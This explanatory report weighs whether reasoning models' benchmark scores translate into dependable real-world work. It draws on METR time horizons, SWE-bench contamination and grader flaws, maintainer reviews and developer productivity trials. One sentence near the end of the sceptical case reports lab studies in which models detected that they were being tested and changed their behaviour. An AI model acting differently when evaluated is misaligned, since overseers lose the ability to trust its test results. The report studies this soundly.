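# Do reasoning models' benchmark gains carry over to reliable real-world performance?

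## What the October 2025 update reported and what its terms mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in late 2024, and other leading AI companies soon followed. These models scored far higher than their predecessors on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring rule, and they improved most in mathematics, programming and science. The evidence is mixed on whether models with high scores also do real jobs reliably, such as accounting or software development.

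In October 2025, the First Key Update to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported to governments that AI systems had reached top marks on demanding tests while their success rates on realistic workplace tasks stayed low. World leaders mandated the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the first edition came out in January 2025. Because the field moves too fast for a yearly volume alone, his team also issues shorter Key Updates between editions. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the first update, and a panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback.

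This matters to anyone who judges the danger of an AI system from its test scores, as AI companies do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out from its tests that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5. Some of these precautions come too early if test scores overstate what a model can do in practice, but people who discount the scores will act too late if the abilities do carry over. The answer may also differ by field. In cyber security, Bengio and colleagues judged that performance in test environments was already carrying over into real effects for both attackers and defenders.

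### How developers make reasoning models

In pre-training, developers train a language model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, from which it learns language and a broad range of facts. Post-training then strengthens particular abilities, and it is the stage that produces reasoning models. Its main technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The reward for earlier chatbots mostly reflected what human raters preferred, whereas for reasoning models it reflects whether the answer is right. For example, the model writes out its steps for an algebra problem, a program compares the result with the known answer, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at breaking a question into parts and working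 through them.

Developers also let these models use more computing power when they answer. In the second full edition of the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a flawed line-by-line justification. A reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Longer chains of reasoning steps also raise scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, though the steps can stray from the problem or repeat.

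Training of this kind needs a reward that a program can compute. A program can check an equation's solution or run tests on a piece of code, but it has no such check for a good memo. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. Benchmark makers also prefer checkable tasks, because most benchmarks rely on an automated grader, a program that marks answers right or wrong without human judgement. Benchmarks therefore tend to sample the kinds of human work on which this training does best, and a rising score is weaker evidence about other kinds. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most evidence on reasoning techniques still came from mathematics and programming, and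 that experts disagreed on how far the gains would spread.

### The high scores and the low ones

The optimistic part of the October update rested on three results. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold medal. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from open-source projects, graded by running tests on the AI's code change. The best models solved over 60% of them, up from almost zero at the start of 2024 and about 40% late that year. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of more than 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects, the best models answered about 26% correctly by August 2025, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024.

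Bengio and colleagues contrasted these with three low success rates: under 40% of tasks in simulated customer service, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and 12% of open-ended web tasks. They also cited a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The percentages come from quite different kinds of test, and one looks different in the original source.

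The customer-service figure comes from *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at the software company Salesforce, filled a real Salesforce system with invented records of a shoe company and wrote 1,170 queries of nine kinds, such as routing a new case to the right employee or spotting a breach of company policy. Nine of the ten professionals who tried it, all daily users of such systems, rated it realistic. In the introduction, the researchers report that the best systems scored below 40% with only general-purpose search tools. That matches the 38.2% scored by GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training. But their results also include the reasoning model o1, which scored 57.7% with the same tools and 64.3% with tools written for the test. In the conference version, which the update cites, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) instead put the best systems below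 58% with the general tools and below 65% with the special ones. The "under 40%" figure is therefore a poor guide to what reasoning models could do on this test, although DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored 35.1% with the general tools and only 9% with the special ones.

The 30% figure has better support. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) simulated a software start-up with a code repository, file store and chat system, and used a language model to play the colleagues. They tested twelve models as agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The best, Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Half of the partial-credit score depends on finishing the task and half on the share of checkpoint points earned, so the agent must have earned about 48% of the points on an average task.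 It often completed part of a task and then failed. Most of the tasks were well defined, and Xu and colleagues warned readers not to infer from the results whether AI could take over a whole job.

The web tasks come from *RealWebAssist* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings of ten people at a US university telling a human assistant aloud what to do on real websites, such as buy an outfit for a formal event or plan a trip to Japan. The AI systems had to identify the right place to click from a screenshot and the session history, without browsing the sites themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 12.1% of the 107 tasks, GPT-4o 10.3% and o1 5.6%, each with a second model to locate the spot on the screen. A task counted as completed only if the system followed every instruction correctly, and tasks averaged nearly eighteen instructions. Each of the three systems got about two-thirds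 of individual steps right.

The Olympiad and Humanity's Last Exam results date from the summer of 2025, while the workplace and web results came from older models from 2024 and early 2025. Some of the gap that the update reported exists because researchers need time to build a realistic test and write it up.

### Reliability and jaggedness

Reliability is how dependably a system succeeds at a given kind of task over repeated attempts. An average score does not measure it. A model that scores 80% might always succeed at four tasks in five and always fail at the fifth, or it might succeed at every task 80% of the time. In the first case, a user can learn which tasks the model can be trusted with. In the second, any task may fail on a given attempt, and the chance of succeeding at one five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

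Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, and it has a 34% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task. If its success rate were 50% on every task, that chance would be 3%. Huang and colleagues measured this kind of consistency directly by running GPT-4o ten times on their customer-service queries. With each of three agent designs, the share of queries on which every attempt succeeded fell steadily as they counted more attempts.

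Jaggedness means that AI ability is uneven across kinds of tasks, strong on some and weak on others that people find no harder. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues contrasted Olympiad mathematics, where AI is strong, with counting the objects in a picture, where it is weak. They also mentioned agents that failed a whole task because of a pop-up advertisement. In one study they cited, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A jagged system can still be reliable within its strong areas if its user knows their limits.

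### The time horizon

METR's time horizon tries to put ability on a scale that people can picture. Its researchers hire professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and time them. They then run an AI agent on each task about six times and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

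where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the leading 50% horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time, had risen from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year. Task length is measured by how long people take, and agents usually finish faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. The tasks are also self-contained and don't cover everything a professional does in that time. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with no background on the project could do in two hours. The horizon is much shorter when agents must succeed more often. In their February edition, Bengio and colleagues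 put the 50% horizon at just over 2 hours and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

Measured horizons have risen a great deal since then. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this looked much too cautious, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous model. METR initially measured Opus 4.6 at 14 and a half hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. Even after the correction, the length of task that a model completes half the time had grown much faster than the length it completes four times in five.

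The exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on. The 95% interval around Cotra's 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the set were still hard enough to separate the best models. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI, so a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times in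 several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially. Newsroom America reported that judgement lagged behind coding: METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

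### The record since October 2025

In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues repeated the finding and called it an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and in use. They blamed benchmarks that were out of date, too narrow, or present in the models' training data. They judged that AI could not yet carry out multi-day projects on its own or reliably automate long or complex tasks. Within weeks, METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 made the two-hour figure they had relied on out of date. The new estimate does not refute their judgment, because it describes success half the time on tidy tasks.

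Several of the tests now leave little room for higher scores. When the February report appeared, leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad undergraduate-level exam, and above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a useful measure.

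Scores on simulated office work have also risen, as far as different tests can be compared. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), the harder successor to the customer-service test, leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when one exchange was enough and 35% when they had to ask follow-up questions. By September 2026, *Salesforce Koa* (2026) listed both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 91% on another set of 97 customer-management tasks. Each task was a full conversation with a simulated customer, and the test checked what the agent had changed in the database. A month later, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) introduced a larger and stricter test, with 555 tasks graded on company policy and the steps taken as well as the outcome. The sixteen systems tested succeeded on 64% to 84% of the tasks, and systems with similar totals differed sharply in how dependable they were from one business area to the next.

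## The case that benchmark scores overstate useful ability

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). A software team could expect the model behind that score to fix four in five of the team's bugs only if four conditions hold: the model did not see the test problems during training, the grader accepts the same work the team would accept, the problems represent what the team does, and the people using the model can turn its ability into results. If any condition fails, the score no longer predicts how well the model will do for the team, although it may still show which of two models is better. All four fail to some extent, so the strength of the case depends on how much difference each failure makes.

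### Tests the model has seen

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid on SWE-bench Verified. Its coding problems come from twelve public Python projects, and AI developers train their models on public code. In the Epoch AI report *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half of the problems came from a single project, the web framework Django. Half of the problems dated from 2020 or earlier.

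In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited two results that suggest models do worse on unfamiliar questions. One came from *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), which tested that year's models and found up to 35% verbatim overlap with SWE-bench Verified, against 18% for other coding benchmarks. The researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed, gave the model the rest of the file and the bug report, and asked it to write the missing functions. They then counted how many runs of five tokens (words, symbols or pieces of them) in the model's answer also appeared in the human fix. Short runs recur in ordinary code, so the 35% does not mean that models had memorised a third of the answers, and it is less informative than the difference between the benchmarks.

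Liang and colleagues also asked models which file contained a bug, giving them only the bug report and the project's name. The best models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but for no more than 53% of problems from projects outside the benchmark. The outside projects included NumPy and pandas, which are about as public and widely used as the benchmark's projects, so general knowledge of popular Python code doesn't easily explain the gap.

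The other result, a drop of as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions, goes further than the original source supports. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 grade-school word problems from a popular benchmark and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new versions. This is a possible sign that the original problems were in the models' training data, though GPT-4o lost almost nothing.

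The 65% came from a different change, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini, a small model without reasoning training, had the largest drop. The stronger o1-preview also did significantly worse with the added clauses. These are all 2024 models, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. The result is also evidence about distraction more than memory. Distraction still matters for real work because people seldom remove irrelevant details from a request.

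In a cleaner test of memory, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the code in SWE-bench Verified without changing what it does. The researchers reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions (so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. To check whether the disguise simply made the problems harder, the researchers also applied it to problems posted after the models' release. The success rate on those problems held steady, although the models used more steps. This suggests that familiarity had helped the models on the older problems. All four models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were small or fairly old, so the effect could be larger or smaller for the leading models.

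Some newer models seem to remember more code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests whether models can build a whole program from a specification. Up to 98% of the twelve-token sequences in Claude Opus 4.8's code also appeared in the original public code, compared with at most 33% for Claude Opus 4.6. But heavy overlap was far from a guarantee that a program would pass.

OpenAI gave contamination as one of its two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. Each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not specify, and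 the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's later history. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure in training. It did not estimate how many points of a model's score came from memorization, and the drops that Chen and colleagues measured are the best available guide to that.

Scores also fall on less familiar tasks outside programming. GDPval is a public set of knowledge-work tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, compared five 2026 models on the public tasks and on its own held-out extension. Every model did worse on the extension, by 13 to 27 points. The extension may contain harder tasks, but a uniform increase in difficulty would not explain why the order of the models also changed. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five, at 78.6%,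 and the highest on the extension, at 65.3%.

### What graders accept

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests used to mark answers were flawed. Its engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the problem description did not mention. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed. In roughly another fifth, the tests checked for features that were not in the problem description.

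These faults make scores too low. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model with no memory of the solutions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that a smaller share of the problems, 5% to 10%, were invalid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In February, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests again rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of all the tasks, and AI agents supervised by humans found them in 4.1%.

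The leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have done so with incomplete work that the tests let through, or by guessing requirements that the instructions left out. Such a score is hard to convert into a rate of useful work, whichever of these flaws affects it more.

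*SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench problems and found that one in five solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong. In a sample of 100 of these wrong solutions, 46 had faulty logic and 29 fixed the main case but missed related ones.

Working code can still fall short of a project's standards. In March 2026, METR compared the verdicts of SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with those of maintainers, the people who decide which code changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects, reviewed 296 AI code changes and 47 human ones without knowing which were which. The AI changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the oldest of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their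 main reason.

The projects had already adopted all 47 human changes, yet maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of them. Competent reviewers can disagree about the same code, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points before it. Even allowing for their strictness with human work, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

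Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem. METR got nearly the same result with a looser standard, which counted every change that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to acceptance.

METR counted most changes that failed the tests as unacceptable without showing them to the maintainers. This could have exaggerated the gap if the tests often rejected good work, as OpenAI's audit might suggest. To check, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which covered problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. Also, a test that would reject some correct solutions can still correctly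 reject a flawed one.

It is much less clear whether the gap was growing. On average, acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, the estimated gap shrank over time.

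METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers reviewed old problems without some of their usual automatic checks, and no model in the study was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. One condition favoured the models: METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would ordinarily require. The study is strong evidence against reading a benchmark score as the share of bugs a model can fix without further help, but weaker evidence about what the same model could do in a normal exchange with a reviewer.

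More recent models face a similar standard in FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the benchmark grades AI code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, so even the best model in its comparison missed the standard about half the time. However, the tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between 49% and 81% does not measure the effect of the grader alone.

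### Work that benchmarks leave out

Even a benchmark with a fair grader and unseen problems may not represent the work people do in a job. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small repairs. According to Brand and Denain, human reviewers judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code could make 39% of the changes in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. Only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. About 87% are bug fixes, whereas software engineers also design new features and work out what vague requests mean. Selecting for clear, checkable problems removed much of the messier work. Brand and Denain still considered the benchmark far more realistic than isolated programming puzzles. They thought a very high score would show that models can fix small and medium problems in Python projects on their own, which would free engineers for other work.

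Most occupations have no comparable test. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's database of 18,797 tasks across 923 occupations. A language model matched each benchmark question to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. The benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and only 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimated that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

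The benchmarks also cover occupations unevenly, reaching 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. They cover lawyers' tasks well but include few tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect both kinds of work to a similar degree. A developer who improves a model's average score on these benchmarks may learn very little about how well it would do a court clerk's work.

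Mercor has a commercial interest in this finding. Its *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* advertises its work supplying human expertise to AI developers, along with its own APEX benchmarks, and gaps in coverage give those developers a reason to buy more of both. The count is also lower because Mercor left out benchmarks on which leading models already score near the top, capped the number for each group of occupations, and included only tests of agents. Mercor calls the results provisional and notes that any incomplete list of benchmarks will understate coverage.

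The database of occupations is also incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that the database doesn't list. A benchmark could therefore cover every task the database lists for a job and still miss part of what people in that job do.

The gaps in coverage don't show that AI fails at the uncovered work. Many of the 923 occupations are largely manual, so nobody would expect a language model to do them, and a model may well do an untested office task as easily as a tested one. An entrance exam also tests only a small part of what a student will need, but such a sample is informative only if ability at the tested tasks goes along with ability at the others. This is much less safe to assume of AI than of people, because AI's abilities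 are more uneven. For most jobs, benchmark scores therefore don't establish whether AI can do the work.

### From the model's ability to the user's results

A model's benchmark score also depends on the software that lets it open files, run commands and try again. Brand and Denain scored a version of DeepSeek-R1 at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with different tools. Users will get less from a model than its published score implies if their tools suit it less well than the developer's, and may get more if their tools are better.

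The gap can be wider when a person has to carry out the work by hand. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited a test in which language models did better than 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

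The trial is consistent with the earlier result because the two measured different things. In a troubleshooting test, someone has already noticed and described the problem, whereas a novice has to notice it, explain it to the model, judge the advice and then do the physical work correctly. The trial found no significant difference, but with 153 people it could have missed a modest benefit, and later models may help more. Still, beating experts at written questions was not enough to clearly improve what beginners achieved.

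Bengio and colleagues also cited laboratory studies in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

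## The case that the gains carry over to real use

People who expect benchmark gains to carry over usually accept that real-world gains lag behind. They argue that a new ability shows up first in tests, because tests are quick to run and don't require anyone to change how they work. It reaches ordinary work later, as models improve and people learn which tasks to give them. OpenAI's *终结能力悬置* (2026), a report on what the company calls a "capability overhang", compares AI to steam engines and semiconductors, whose largest economic gains came once they were in wide everyday use. If this is right, a study that finds little benefit may only reflect the models and work habits of its time. Many of the studies behind the sceptical case, including METR's study of maintainers, are open to this objection.

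People are giving AI agents more work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI staff and contractors produced these figures, which count requests whether or not the user used the result.

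### Developers with and without AI

The developer trial that Bengio and colleagues cited in October 2025 did measure results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the METR researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When the developers used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

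Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers already knew the projects well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues wrote that later models might speed up developers even in this setting. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. The same developer had kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

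In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The estimate for returning developers still moved 37 percentage points in AI's favour in under a year, although these ten may not be typical of the original sixteen.

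METR considers the second result unreliable. The design required people to do about half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many no longer wanted to, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Developers who did other work while their agents ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

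The missing people and tasks are mostly those for which developers expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understates the time AI saves. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. That reasoning assumes the developers' expectations were roughly right, but in the first trial they were badly wrong. Developers may also prefer to work with AI because it takes less effort, whether or not it is faster; one compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

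TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the trial's public data to check whether developers' expectations predicted the gains. AI reduced task time by 6% across all developers. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so the expectations had some predictive value. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that it resembled the tasks and the developer with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to 20%. These assumptions favour a large effect, but the true figure could be higher still because no reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted.

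METR has since tried methods that don't ask anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not worth much. Even the value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents gave estimates of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of these respondents and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

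The latest result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a model-training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

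This is direct evidence that a better model can bring a practical gain. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so nobody had reason to refuse to take part to avoid working without it. But the pilot covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time AI saves overall.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have the newest models and employees well practiced in using them, so practical gains should appear there early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to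 35%, so agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they had learned to choose more suitable tasks, the rate would rise even if the models had not improved. That would still be a practical gain of the kind the optimistic view predicts. If they had started giving agents more ambitious tasks, the figures would understate the models' progress.

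The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI put their success rate from August to mid-October at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying "humans are still central to AI development".

These rates are far below what Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon might suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents were still completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received. The two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's tasks are self-contained and OpenAI counted only work that needed no human intervention. Still, performance on real research seems to have been improving quickly, though from a much lower level than the tests implied.

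Google DeepMind's experience looks less favourable. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

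AI was still doing most of the coding. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that AI made 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September. Yet only 11.9% of the requests to add changes to the shared code counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. Good code that took three short prompts would fall within the other 88%, even if the AI had saved an engineer hours of work, so this figure is compatible with large savings. The steady index is stronger evidence against a speed-up, but it doesn't settle the matter, because AI's help could have offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred as improvements became harder to find.

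In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing abilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This does not strictly contradict the October report, since AI could be a major factor in progress that continues at its old rate. Where the two differ, the report deserves more weight because it rests on internal measurements, while the interview rests on an executive's judgement of his own lab.

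METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

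Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also measures progress largely by benchmark scores. It is evidence that AI helps researchers with their jobs, but a reader could accept it and still doubt that higher scores mean more useful models.

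Another estimate starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. The company reported that they merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic model to convert this into research output:

U = M^β

Here U is the factor by which a researcher's output grows, M is the growth in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, U is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

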